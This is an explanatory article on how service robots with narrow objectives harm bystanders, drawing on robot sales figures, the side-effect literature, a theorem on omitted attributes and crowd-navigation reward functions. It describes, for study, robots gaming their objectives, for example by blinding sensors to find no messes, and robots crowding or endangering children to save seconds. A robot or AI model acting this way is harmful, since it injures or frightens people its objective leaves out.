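# Harm to bystanders from service robots with narrow objectives

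## Service robots, bystanders and the objectives robots are given

A service robot does useful work for people outside industrial production, such as scrubbing a supermarket floor, carrying plates in a restaurant, patrolling a shopping mall or dancing for a crowd. Designers usually build it for one narrow task, which it often carries out around people who have no part in that task. It can push them, hit them, block their way or continue its task without responding to them. Small children are especially at risk because they are light, low to the ground and hard to predict. Some of the harm comes from the goal that designers wrote into the software, and some comes from weak sensors, long braking distances or careless operation. The subject is difficult largely because these causes are hard to tell apart.

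ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a service robot more loosely, as one "that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, explains in *World Robotics* (2025) that the 2021 revision dropped an older clause that kept service robots out of industrial automation. IFR still sorts robots mainly by what they do, which is closer to the everyday sense of "service robot". ISO also requires "a degree of autonomy", so a machine that a person steers remotely the whole time counts as a "robotic device" and not as a robot, although the distinction makes no difference to a bystander in its path.

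### Who counts as a bystander

A bystander is a person near a service robot who neither uses nor supervises it, such as a shopper in a store aisle, a hotel guest walking to the lift, or a toddler on the carpet while a parent's robot vacuum is running.

The IFR makes a similar distinction when it classifies transport robots. In a warehouse closed to the public, only trained people may cross the robot's path, and the supplier can expect all of them to know the "dos and don'ts". The supplier can't expect this in a hospital or a restaurant, so the robot has to anticipate unsafe behaviour by the people around it and react safely, for example by slowing down or stopping.

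Service robots must take on much more of the burden of keeping people safe than factory robots do. Factory safety relies partly on the worker, who stays out of the marked zone, knows which way the arm swings and can find the stop button. A bystander can't be relied on in this way, because she has not agreed to any risk and nobody has told her what the robot will do next. She may also be a toddler, a blind person, someone looking at her phone, or a four-year-old who thinks the robot is a toy.

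The industry's labels can mislead. IFR calls a robot "professional" if it needs a trained operator, and its examples include delivery robots and cleaning robots for public places, but the people around these robots have no such training. A "consumer" robot needs no trained person at all. At home, the owner has at least chosen the robot and perhaps read the manual, but a visitor or a baby has not.

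### How many of these robots there are

Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to IFR's press release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (30 September 2026). Transport and logistics robots accounted for 117,500 of them. Hospitality robots, mostly guides, information points and telepresence machines, came second and professional cleaning robots third. The release gives no unit count for cleaning robots. The latest count, in IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), is more than 25,000 sold in 2024, up 34%. Most of these robots clean floors, and the trade magazine Industrial Production lists airports, supermarkets and shopping centres as typical sites.

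Delivery robots are harder to count. The 117,500 transport robots include warehouse carriers that never meet the public, as well as machines that bring food to tables or carry parcels along pavements. IFR's *service robots see global growth boom* reports that robots for indoor sites without public traffic were the most important class within transport in the 2024 figures. These suppliers therefore sold at most 117,500 delivery robots for use among the public, and probably far fewer.

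Two smaller groups of robots matter because of where they work. Suppliers reported 3,128 search, rescue and security robots for 2024, and according to Industrial Production, three out of four are in security services. IFR counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 and says that, in current applications, a person often has to operate them remotely.

Household robots far outnumber the heavier service robots that could do more damage. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. Robots for domestic tasks, such as vacuums and lawnmowers, made up 97% of that market in 2024. The typical service robot with a bystander nearby is therefore a small household appliance.

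These figures are annual sales, not robots in operation. The 2026 edition is based on a sample of 238 suppliers, which IFR does not scale up to the whole industry. IFR also strongly discourages comparing editions. For example, it reported 20.1 million consumer robots for 2024 in the 2025 edition. Comparing that with the 34.2 million for 2025 would imply growth of 70%, but IFR's own growth figure is 37%.

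### Inside a floor-cleaning robot

A robot scrubber about the size of a shopping trolley may clean a supermarket during opening hours. A typical machine of this kind runs its software in layers.

A service robot first collects data from its sensors. A laser scanner sweeps a flat beam around the robot and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. Depth cameras cover some of the space above and below the beam. Counters on the wheels record how far each wheel has turned, and a bumper closes a switch when it touches something.

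The software uses these readings to maintain a map, usually a grid of small squares each marked free, occupied or unknown, and to estimate the robot's position on it. A shopper appears on the map as a few occupied squares. Unless another program identifies people, the rest of the software treats a shopper the same way as a stack of crates.

The next component is the planner. One part of it lays out a route that covers the whole floor. Another part, running several times a second, generates possible movements for the next few seconds, scores each one and picks the best. The scoring rule is the robot's objective, which its software tries to maximise. Engineers often write it as a cost to minimise, which is the same thing with the sign flipped. In theoretical work it is usually called a utility function. When a robot learns by trial and error, it is called a reward function, because the software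 awards points after each action and the learning process shifts behaviour towards whatever earned more of them. A robot can also use scores that an engineer wrote by hand, without any learning. Whether the robot learns matters less to a bystander than one might expect, because its movements depend on what the score contains either way.

Motor control turns the chosen movement into wheel speeds and keeps the wheels at those speeds. It works with speeds and currents and has no information about people.

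A separate safety function operates independently of these layers. In a large machine, this may be a second scanner or a bumper with its own controller, which brakes the wheels when something enters a fixed zone, regardless of the planner's output. This is called a protective stop. A small home vacuum may have little more than its bumper and low weight to limit harm.

A toy calculation shows how the objective affects a robot's behaviour around bystanders. Suppose a floor-scrubbing robot earns 1 point for every square metre it cleans, loses 0.1 points for every second that passes and loses 50 points if it hits something. A shopper stands in the aisle reading a label. Squeezing past her cleans 6 square metres in 10 seconds and scores 6 − 1 = 5. Waiting until she moves on cleans the same area in 25 seconds and scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. The robot therefore squeezes past. She has to jump back, but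 the objective does not count that, and the 50-point penalty does not apply because the robot does not hit her. If the designer changes only the objective, subtracting 2 points for passing within half a metre of a person, squeezing past scores 3 and the robot waits.

The first version is a narrow objective: it scores the task and leaves out other things that people care about.

### The vase

The cleaning robot entered the safety literature through a thought experiment in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper uses a robot that tidies an office with ordinary cleaning tools to illustrate five kinds of accident in machine learning. The robot might switch off its vision so that it finds no messes, try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

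Amodei and colleagues explain the vase with an even simpler task. A robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its path. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also scrape the walls or short out the sockets, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption in advance. The vase therefore stands for anything the objective omits. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so a robot that maximises it may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on the task. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should have written something closer to "do the task subject to common-sense constraints", which is very hard to turn into a score.

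A thought experiment about a fictional robot doesn't show how often real scrubbers do this. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and described the paper's five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

Unlike a vase, a person moves, and may walk into the robot's path or step aside and so make the inconsiderate route the quickest. Amodei and colleagues come close to discussing bystanders when they say that side effects are a stand-in for what really matters, which is harm to the interests of others. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it.

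A side effect is an unwanted result of a robot's actions besides the intended one. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that its designers have carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians, but that soaks them by driving through a puddle at full speed. If the car's objective is to minimise travel time, full speed is the best choice.

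They sort side effects by several properties, two of which explain why harm to bystanders can go unnoticed. The first is whether the side effect prevents the robot from finishing its task. Designers quickly find out about side effects that do, but those that don't are typically hard to identify at design time. Most harm to bystanders is presumably of this second kind. The scrubber that made a shopper jump still finished the aisle, and a log of completed aisles would record a success. The other property is whether the robot can observe the effect, which is different from recognising it as bad. A robot may register a scratch it left on a wall, or a frightened child in plain view of its camera, and have no information that anyone minds.

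Saisubramanian and colleagues also conjecture that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not serious enough for anyone to take the product out of service. They do not attribute every side effect to the objective. For example, self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to run into obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The instruction was sensible, but the cars lacked the information that gulls fly off when a car edges forward, which their engineers later added.

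### Four causes of the same bruise

Suppose the supermarket scrubber strikes a four-year-old on the leg at the end of an aisle. From the bruise alone nobody could tell which of these things happened:

1. The objective omits the person. The robot had the child on its map and could have waited, but the score gave no reason to leave her more room.
2. The robot does not detect the person. She stood below the scanner's beam or came out from behind a shelf, or the software took her for something else. The score might have protected her if she had been on the map.
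3. The robot detects the person but cannot stop. Everything upstream worked, and the machine was too fast or too heavy for the distance that was left.
4. A scripted or remotely steered motion ignores the surroundings. The robot was playing back a fixed routine, or an operator was driving it through a camera with a poor view. No planner was weighing anything at that moment.

Amodei and colleagues make part of this distinction. They separate harm from a wrong objective, which occurs even if the robot learns perfectly, from harm that occurs when the objective is correct but the robot acts on bad beliefs. Harm to a person omitted from the objective is the first kind, and harm to a person the robot fails to detect is largely the second. Their paper concentrates on systems that learn, so accidents involving brakes or dance routines fall mostly outside it, which limits how well the vase example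 explains accidents with service robots.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Improving the planner's score does not protect a child the scanner missed. Better scanning helps with that, but it does little if the score gives no weight to what the scanner detects. Shorter braking distances help with collisions of any cause, as long as something triggers the brakes. A robot that follows a fixed routine has no score to improve, so someone has to add sensing or keep the crowd back.

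Real cases will not always fit a single category. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on her floor in South Korea as an example of a side effect, but they also say it mistook her hair for dust, which is a detection failure. They add that the problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. A design team that never pictured people lying on the floor would have had little reason to include them in the robot's objective or design the sensors to detect them. Similarly, a robot that "could not stop" may have been going too fast because its objective heavily penalized time. At twice the speed, the same brakes need four times the distance to stop it.

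A good protective stop can prevent collisions even when the robot's objective is bad, because it halts the machine regardless of the planner's output. But it doesn't help a wheelchair user when a robotic floor scrubber blocks their way out of an aisle, and the stop may have caused the blockage.

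## Why a narrow objective ignores people who are not in it

Like the vase, a person left out of the objective does not affect the score. Two movements that clean the same area in the same time score the same, even if one runs a wheel into somebody's foot. The score does not reward hitting the foot either, so the harm comes from indifference rather than hostility.

A robot that gives no weight to people does little harm until a person and its task compete for the same thing. A floor scrubber may ignore shoppers at all hours, but this harms nobody when it works in an empty supermarket at night. For a cleaning robot, the competition is usually over floor space or time. A shopper may be standing on floor that the robot would earn points for cleaning, or the robot may lose points for the seconds it takes to go around her. Any consideration for her then lowers the score, so the planner picks the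 inconsiderate option.

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because they push the world away from a state that people may already have arranged to suit themselves. That seems right for bystanders, since someone sitting on a carpet usually wants to be there, though the disturbance could in principle be welcome.

### A child on the carpet

Take an invented robot vacuum that scores 1 point for every square metre it cleans and loses 0.05 points per second. A small child is sitting on 2 square metres of carpet that still need cleaning. The planner has four options:

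| Option | Area cleaned | Time | Score | Score after subtracting 5 for contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through, shoving the child aside | 2 m² | 20 s | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| Crowd the child until she moves | 2 m² | 25 s | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Return later | 2 m² | 30 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skip the spot | 0 | 0 s | 0 | 0 |

Pushing scores highest, but it beats coming back later by only half a point, because it is ten seconds faster. Without the time penalty, the three ways of cleaning the spot would all score 2 points.

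Suppose the designer sees this happen and subtracts 5 points for touching a person. Pushing drops to −4, so crowding now scores highest. The robot drives up to the child with its brushes spinning and stays just short of her until she scrambles away. The penalty doesn't apply because the robot doesn't touch her, but she may be terrified or back into a table leg, and neither harm lowers the robot's score.

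The designer can fix this too, by subtracting a penalty for crowding. Any penalty above 0.25 makes returning later the highest-scoring of the four options. But the robot may also be able to wait in the doorway, which cuts the total time to 28 seconds. That option scores 0.6, so the robot waits there and blocks the child's way out.

Including a harm in the objective does not prevent it if the penalty is too small. With a contact penalty of 0.2 points instead of 5, pushing scores 0.8 and still beats crowding. Even if the designer sets the penalty at 5, a planner can reduce it to 0.2 by multiplying it by the estimated chance of contact. For example, it might estimate that chance at 4% because children usually shuffle aside.

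Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study this kind of error in general. Their agents' objectives include everything that humans care about, but may trade one thing against another at the wrong rate. In one example, a restaurant agent has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction. For some wrong exchange rates, its best plan gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They prove that such objectives exist under certain conditions, but do not estimate how likely a designer is to end up with one.

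### Seven ways to sort the harm

Crowding the child is a side effect, and Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties. Their examples are mostly scratched walls, dirty rugs and puddles, but the properties also apply fairly well to side effects on people.

| Property | Possible values | Invented cases with a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A startled shopper; a broken leg |
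| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | A blocked aisle clears when the robot leaves; a scar stays |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | The robot could wait for the child; it cannot clean a narrow corridor without blocking it |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot rarely meets crawling children in an office and meets them daily in a nursery |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A wide robot always blocks a narrow aisle; a robot on a wet floor sometimes slides into an ankle |
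| Observability | Full, partial or none | A bumper registers contact; a map of occupied squares has no entry for fear |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A child who grabs the robot in fright stops the cleaning; one who flinches does not |

Crowding the child speeds up the task because it frightens her off the carpet, so exclusivity needs a third value here. This is worse than a harm that merely goes unnoticed, because a better planner will produce it more reliably.

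The average frequency of a side effect can also mislead. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a side effect may be rare across all uses but common in a small subset of them. A supplier that averages over every customer could report that its robot very rarely frightens children, even if it frightens a child every morning in a few nurseries.

When a side effect is unavoidable, somebody has to decide how much task performance to give up. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this is hard when the objective and the side effect are measured in different units. The 5 points in the carpet example were an attempt to express a shove in square metres. They also observe that a user may learn of an unavoidable side effect and accept it, in which case it need not count as a fault in the objective. That works for an owner whose own wall gets scratched, but not for a supermarket manager who accepts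 that the robot will bruise shoppers.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

The outcome of the vacuum example depends on the numbers invented for it, so it doesn't prove a general claim. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something out of an objective necessarily leads to a bad outcome.

Their model represents the world as *L* numbers called attributes, each measuring something a human cares about. For a shop, these might be clean floor, free aisle space, quiet, and customers' safety. The human's utility *U* rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a constraint function *C*, which also rises with every attribute, may not exceed zero. Once the resources are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

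The human cannot list all *L* attributes, so the robot gets a proxy utility, a score that depends on only *J* of them. The robot then changes the world step by step and, by assumption, eventually raises the proxy as high as the resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state. If the shop still had more free aisle space than the minimum, the robot could take a little of it and use the freed resources to clean slightly more floor. That would raise the proxy, so the state wasn't final.

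In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's informal claim that an optimiser will often set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. For a cleaning robot, brush noise could be one such variable. If faster brushes clean better and the score leaves out noise, the robot will run its brushes as fast as the motor allows, however loud they get.

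An attribute can be at its lower bound without disaster, since the bound may be quite comfortable. The main theorem therefore adds a condition. For any level of utility *u*, the states that the resources allow and that are at least as good as *u* must form a compact set when the lower bounds are ignored. Loosely, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below *u*.

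If that holds for every *u*, the theorem applies to any incomplete proxy that rises with its attributes, any unmentioned attribute and any *u*, however low. For each such combination there is a threshold, and if the attribute can fall below it, full optimisation ends with utility at *u* or lower, whichever optimisation method the robot uses. The converse also holds, so without compactness the guarantee fails. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, provided that the value added by each extra unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero.

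Another invented example shows how this typically happens. A shop has 100 minutes of aisle time to divide between scrubbing and leaving the aisle free for shoppers. The value of a split is the square root of the scrubbing minutes plus the square root of the free minutes, so both have diminishing returns. The shop starts with 10 minutes of scrubbing and 90 free, worth about 12.6. As the robot takes more time, the value climbs to 14.1 at an even split, falls back to 12.6 at 90 minutes of scrubbing, and ends at 10 when shoppers have none left. The robot's score rises throughout because it counts only scrubbing. Someone who tested the robot only up to the halfway point would conclude that more scrubbing is good for everyone.

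The loss stops at 10 because free minutes can't go below zero. This limit illustrates Neth's first objection to the theorem. The theorem shows that optimisation would be ruinous if the lower bounds were low enough, but they may not be. His other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things get.

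He proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds when some attribute the objective leaves out is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Full optimisation then leaves things worse than they were at the start. The aisle example meets this condition, since 10 is less than 12.6. Real shops very probably meet it too, because a spotless supermarket in which customers have no room to walk is worse than a slightly dirty one.

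Neth also compares attributes to parties bargaining over fixed resources, where those the objective doesn't mention have no representative. This is almost literally true of bystanders, because the supermarket and the supplier agree on what the robot should do and the customers have no part in the negotiation.

The original model does not capture this well because it has only one human. Its attributes are things that matter to the person the robot works for, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. A manager who cares about clean floors but not about startled customers could write a complete objective, one that covers everything he cares about, and the robot would still crowd people. Bystanders can be missing from the robot's objective, from the concerns of the person it works for, or from both.

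### Keeping everything else as it was

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that omission is harmless if two conditions hold. The robot must be required to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and the proxy must score the remaining attributes exactly as the human would with the others fixed there. The proxy then equals the human's utility in every state the robot can reach, so any action that raises the score also raises the human's utility.

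In the carpet example, the unmentioned attributes include the child's place on the floor, her calm and her unbruised legs. Shoving changes all of them, crowding changes at least two, and waiting in the doorway blocks her way out. The rule removes all three options without anyone having to anticipate crowding. The best remaining option is returning later, which scores 0.5 points.

The proof takes one line because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. Building such a robot is harder, because it would have to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a difficult problem. Children also move around and cry whatever the robot does, so a designer would first have to define "constant" for a room with a child in it.

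### How far a cleaning robot fits the model

A cleaning robot clearly meets the requirement of an incomplete objective. No score lists everything that shoppers care about.

A shop robot only sometimes fits the model's requirement that improving any attribute uses up shared resources. In a real shop, the robot can often be considerate of shoppers without doing its task any worse. If two routes take equally long, it loses no time by choosing the one farther from a shopper, and even a tiny weight on distance is enough to make it do so. The task and consideration for shoppers do compete in narrow aisles and at busy hours, but mostly not at night.

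The lower bound is the worst condition in which the robot can leave a person, so it depends on the machine. A light home vacuum can frighten a child and perhaps scratch her, while a heavy scrubber can do much worse. A protective stop or a lower top speed raises that bound without changing the objective, so in Neth's terms the hardware can protect people from a bad score.

The theorem's assumption of full optimisation is the one that fits a cleaning robot least well. The part of the planner that scores movements looks only a few seconds ahead, and the robot can earn no more points once the floor is clean. The theorem describes where an optimiser ends up in the long run, and Neth stresses that it doesn't establish how fast the optimiser gets there. It therefore can't predict what happens in one evening of scrubbing. For today's machines, the theorem is better evidence about the direction in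 which a narrow score pushes than about how much harm results.

### Robots that follow a fixed route

An engineer could object that commercial cleaning robots hardly optimise anything. They follow a coverage route and avoid obstacles, so arguments about utility functions would not apply to them.

*Coverage Path Planning* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveys 125 works on how robots cover an area, and many of the methods are simple. With a map, a planner can divide the free floor into cells and have the robot sweep each one back and forth. Without a map, some methods choose the next spot by fixed rules, such as always trying directions in the same order. A robot using these methods never compares shoving a child with waiting for her. If it hits someone, a problem with its sensors or brakes is a more likely explanation than its objective.

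Theory also gives the objection some support. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse agents that pursue a fixed score for outcomes. Under their conditions, disaster comes from extraordinary competence, simple or random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited abilities does useful work. But their analysis concerns catastrophes, not lesser harms such as an injury to a bystander. Their example of harmless incompetence is a humanoid robot with an untrained controller, which falls over and lies there. A toddler standing beside it would be in danger. Weak optimisation protects people from harmful strategies a robot might devise, but not from a heavy robot falling on them.

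The better reply to the engineer is that a route rule also reflects a decision about what counts, because somebody chose the rule, usually by measuring how well it performed. Shen and colleagues describe the aim of the field as complete coverage with as little path length, overlap, turning and energy use as possible. *TRACE* (2026) compares its coverage planner with five others on coverage time, path length, overlap and number of turns. Pinning a shopper against a shelf doesn't worsen a route's score on any of these measures unless it also delays the robot. The engineer does the optimising instead of the robot, but the objective still leaves out the same people.

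A fixed rule that uses no score can cause the same crowding. One method in the survey by Shen and colleagues drives the robot along the edges of obstacles and of the uncovered area, keeping them on the same side, so that its path forms a spiral. If the map shows a seated child as an obstacle, this rule would take the robot round her at close range. A rule that sends the robot back to missed spots would instead give the child time to leave, although its author may only have wanted complete coverage.

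*Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (2026) describes a robot that plans its path in advance around mapped obstacles. A good plan is measured by how completely the robot sweeps the area. Pedestrians are not on the map, so they have no influence on the planned route. The robot reacts to them when they appear, which can interrupt the route.

Route planning can also account for more than path length. Li and Cheng (2025), in *Unidirectional-Road-Network-Based Global Path Planning for Cleaning Robots in Semi-Structured Environments*, argue that planners focused on path length usually neglect local traffic rules, which forces the robot to replan often and raises the risk of collisions. Their planner gives the robot a network of one-way lanes and lets it cut across only near the start and the goal. If they are right, a designer can lower the risk by changing only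 the route. However, the improvement they report is in balancing short paths against keeping to the lanes, not in the number of collisions.

Fixed routes have one advantage for bystanders, which is that the harm is repetitive. A robot that blocks the same aisle at six every evening will annoy the same people until a member of staff moves the route. A robot that searches for high scores may cause a different problem in every room. Many robots combine the two methods, and the engineer's objection covers only the route. It doesn't cover the short-range part of the planner, which decides how closely to pass a person and may or may not include that distance in its score.

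## How navigation software scores people, progress and collisions

Researchers who train robots to cross crowds include the distance to people in the score. Many use the same short reward function or a close variant. Its numbers are public, so anyone can calculate which behaviour it favours.

### The standard reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, took the reward over from two earlier papers. Their robot learns by trial and error in a simulation, where it has to cross a circle 8 metres wide while simulated people cross it too. At every time step it receives the points in the first row of this table that applies:

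| What happened during the step | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot overlapped with a person | −0.25 |
| The gap to the nearest person fell below 0.2 m | −0.1 plus half the gap in metres |
| The robot reached its goal | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The second row sets the discomfort distance, below which the robot starts to lose points. The penalty rises from zero at 20 centimetres to 0.05 at 10 centimetres and 0.1 just short of contact. The robot incurs no penalty for passing someone at full speed with 21 centimetres to spare, or for blocking a doorway when the nearest person is a metre away.

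The simulation represents the robot and people as circles and registers only whether the robot's circle overlaps a person's, so brushing a sleeve incurs the same penalty as a full-speed impact. A collision usually ends the run, so the score doesn't reflect what the robot would do next, such as backing off or pushing on. Losing the chance to earn 1 point when the run ends is also a larger punishment than the 0.25 points deducted for the collision.

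Seven years later, *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same four rows. In its harder test, 20 people start on a circle with a radius of 6 metres. A robot trained in such crowds with the standard reward collided in 12.9% of runs. When Zhou and colleagues also subtracted points for abrupt changes in the curve of its path, the collision rate fell to 9.8%.

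Their measure of discomfort rose slightly at the same time, from 7.6% to 9.0%. It counts a robot that comes within 0.5 metres of someone without touching them, but the reward only penalises gaps below 0.2 metres. A pass at 0.3 metres therefore counts as discomfort in the evaluation but was not penalised in training.

### What a delay costs

The standard reward has no term for time. Speed matters because of discounting, which multiplies a reward by a number below 1 for every unit of time the robot takes to get it. Chen and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, which shrinks a reward by 10% for each second of delay if the robot's preferred speed is 1 metre per second. At the start of the run, reaching the goal after 10 seconds is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349 points, and reaching it after 12 seconds is worth 0.282.

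Suppose this robot can go through a gap between two people in 10 seconds or take a risk-free detour of 12 seconds. A collision in the gap would happen after 5 seconds, when the penalty of 0.25 is discounted to 0.148. If the chance of a collision is *p*, the gap scores 0.349(1 − *p*) − 0.148*p*, compared with 0.282 for the detour. The robot therefore scores higher by taking the gap to save two seconds, as long as the chance of hitting somebody is below about 13%.

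Zhou and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99. If it applies once per step and a step lasts a quarter of a second, a one-second delay reduces a reward's value by about 4%, and a risk of up to about 6% is worth taking in the same choice. A technical setting that seems unrelated to bystanders can therefore halve the risk worth taking.

The published scores include a real example of this preference. Chen and colleagues compared their robot with ORCA, a rule-based method that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. With a small extra margin around the robot, ORCA never hit anyone or came within 20 centimetres, and took 12.3 seconds on average. An older learning method called CADRL took 10.8 seconds, but it collided in 3% of 500 runs and spent a tenth of its time inside the discomfort distance. CADRL still got the higher average score, 0.291 against 0.284.

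The difference is small, and speed and safety often go together. The best robot in that comparison took 10.6 seconds, had no collisions and scored 0.334. Chen and colleagues had designed it to account for how people in a crowd affect one another, and better prediction helped it find routes that were both fast and clear. The score matters most to a bystander when no such route exists.

### Separate penalties for children, adults and cyclists

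A reward can also treat collisions differently depending on whom the robot hits. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky (2024) designed such a reward for pavement delivery robots in *Robot Navigation with Entity-Based Collision Avoidance Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which calls the method EB-CADRL. The reward deducts 0.5 points for hitting a static obstacle, 1 for an adult, 1.5 for a cyclist and 2 for a child. They justify the order by how unpredictable each is and how serious a collision would be.

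The discomfort distance is 0.2 metres for children and cyclists, and 0.1 metres for adults, which is half the standard value. The penalties within it are mild. A robot following 10 centimetres behind a child loses 0.1 points per second, while the standard reward, with quarter-second steps, would subtract 0.2 per second.

A robot that reaches its goal earns 1 point plus a time bonus of up to 1, which shrinks to zero at the time limit. If the run ends in a collision or a timeout, the robot still gets credit for the share of the distance to the goal that it has covered. This credit helps training because a robot that never arrives can still learn which movements bring it closer. It also means that a collision scores better the closer the robot is to its goal. Hitting a child scores −2 at the start of the trip and almost −1 just short of the goal.

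For the experiment, Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky simulated adults, children and cyclists crossing a square with sides of 11 metres. Their speeds and sizes overlapped, so the robot could not reliably tell a child from an adult by these alone, but the simulator supplied the correct label. The others avoided one another and ignored the robot. The comparison robot, SARL-GP, used the network that Chen and colleagues had developed and a reward with credit for getting closer to the goal. Each robot completed 1,000 test runs:

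| Result | SARL-GP | EB-CADRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Hit anything | 20.7% | 6.8% |
| Hit a child | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Hit an adult | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Hit a cyclist | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Hit an obstacle | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| Neither arrived nor collided (by subtraction) | 11.2% | 25.1% |

Collisions with children fell from 29 to 2 in 1,000 runs. The new robot did not complete more trips, despite the higher success rate claimed in the paper's conclusion. The fall in collisions matches the rise in unfinished runs. This is better for people on the pavement, but a delivery company might disagree, because in a quarter of its trips the robot hits nothing but still fails to arrive.

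It is less clear that the separate penalties caused the improvement. EB-CADRL also added a time bonus and, if SARL-GP kept the standard penalty of 0.25, at least doubled the penalty for every kind of collision. Collisions with obstacles fell by two thirds even though obstacles had the lowest penalty. In another test, Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky kept the new reward but removed the labels, and the robot hit a child in 0.1% of runs either way. Heavier penalties in general may explain much of the improvement, but collisions with children were too rare to settle the question.

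The distances fit the scoring better, because a robot whose reward tolerates closer passes by adults would be expected to make them. In encounters closer than 30 centimetres, the average gap to children grew from 13.1 to 16.5 centimetres, while the gap to adults shrank from 13.0 to 11.8. These values come from the paper's results table, but its discussion gives the opposite pattern.

In December 2025 the same two researchers, Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, extended the method to longer trips in *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation*. They simulated streets from maps of a large European city, in areas 200 metres across. A conventional route planner finds a path and places checkpoints along it, and the robot earns 0.3 points for each one it reaches. The reward for reaching the destination rises from 1 to 3, and every collision penalty rises by 0.5,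 bringing the penalty for hitting a child to 2.5.

This robot reached its goal in 83.6% of 1,000 test runs, compared with 64.9% for EB-CADRL. It hit a child in 0.4% of runs, compared with 1.5% for EB-CADRL. Total collisions were similar, at 12.3% and 12.8%, so most of the gain came from finishing trips that would otherwise have timed out. Without points for checkpoints, the robot's success rate fell to 61.5% and its rate of collisions with children rose to 0.8%. That is an increase from four runs to eight, too small to show that rewarding progress protects children. The results do suggest that a robot with a good route can make more progress without putting children at greater risk.

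### How much risk the score permits

The numbers in these rewards determine how much risk to a child is treated as acceptable to save the robot a given amount of time. Leaving out discounting at first makes this easier to calculate.

Under the 2024 reward, the fastest successful run earns 2 points: 1 for arriving and the full time bonus of 1. The slowest success earns 1. A robot that hits a child halfway to the goal loses 2 points and gets 0.5 for the distance covered, which makes −1.5. Suppose it can choose between a fast route with a chance *p* of hitting a child halfway and a slow route with no risk. The fast route has the higher expected score if

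2(1 − *p*) − 1.5*p* > 1,

which is true for any *p* below 2/7, or about 29%. For an adult the collision scores −0.5 and the limit is 40%.

The robot faces a second choice when it is halfway to the goal and has no safe way forward. It can wait until time runs out, which earns 0.5 points for the distance covered, or risk a collision to arrive at the last moment. The table gives the highest collision risk at which the risky option scores higher than waiting. The figure for the 2025 reward excludes checkpoint points.

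| Choice | Person at risk | 2024 reward | 2025 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest arrival instead of slowest | Child | 29% | 17% |
| Fastest arrival instead of slowest | Adult | 40% | 20% |
| Slowest arrival instead of timing out halfway | Child | 20% | 50% |
| Slowest arrival instead of timing out halfway | Adult | 33% | 63% |

The larger reward for arriving can make a robot more cautious or less. A collision ends the run and forfeits the reward, so the robot should take fewer chances to save time. But the larger reward also gives it more reason to risk a collision when the alternative is giving up, and an attempt with an even chance of hitting a child can score as well as giving up. A designer who looked only at the penalty for hitting a child, which rose from 2 to 2.5, would miss this.

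These percentages describe what the scoring permits. In testing, the trained EB-CADRL robot hit a child in 0.2% of runs. One reason the rate was lower than the scoring permits is that few decisions involve the full difference between the fastest and slowest arrival. If a risky route saves only a tenth of that time, the permitted chance of hitting a child falls to about 3%. Often a clear route is also available, and then taking a risk would not improve the robot's score.

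Discounting can raise or lower the limits. It makes a late arrival worth less, which favours the risky route. But a collision happens before the arrival it prevents, so discounting shrinks the penalty less than the reward, which favours caution. The robot doesn't calculate these probabilities explicitly. It learns from its training runs how many points a situation usually leads to, and those estimates can be wrong.

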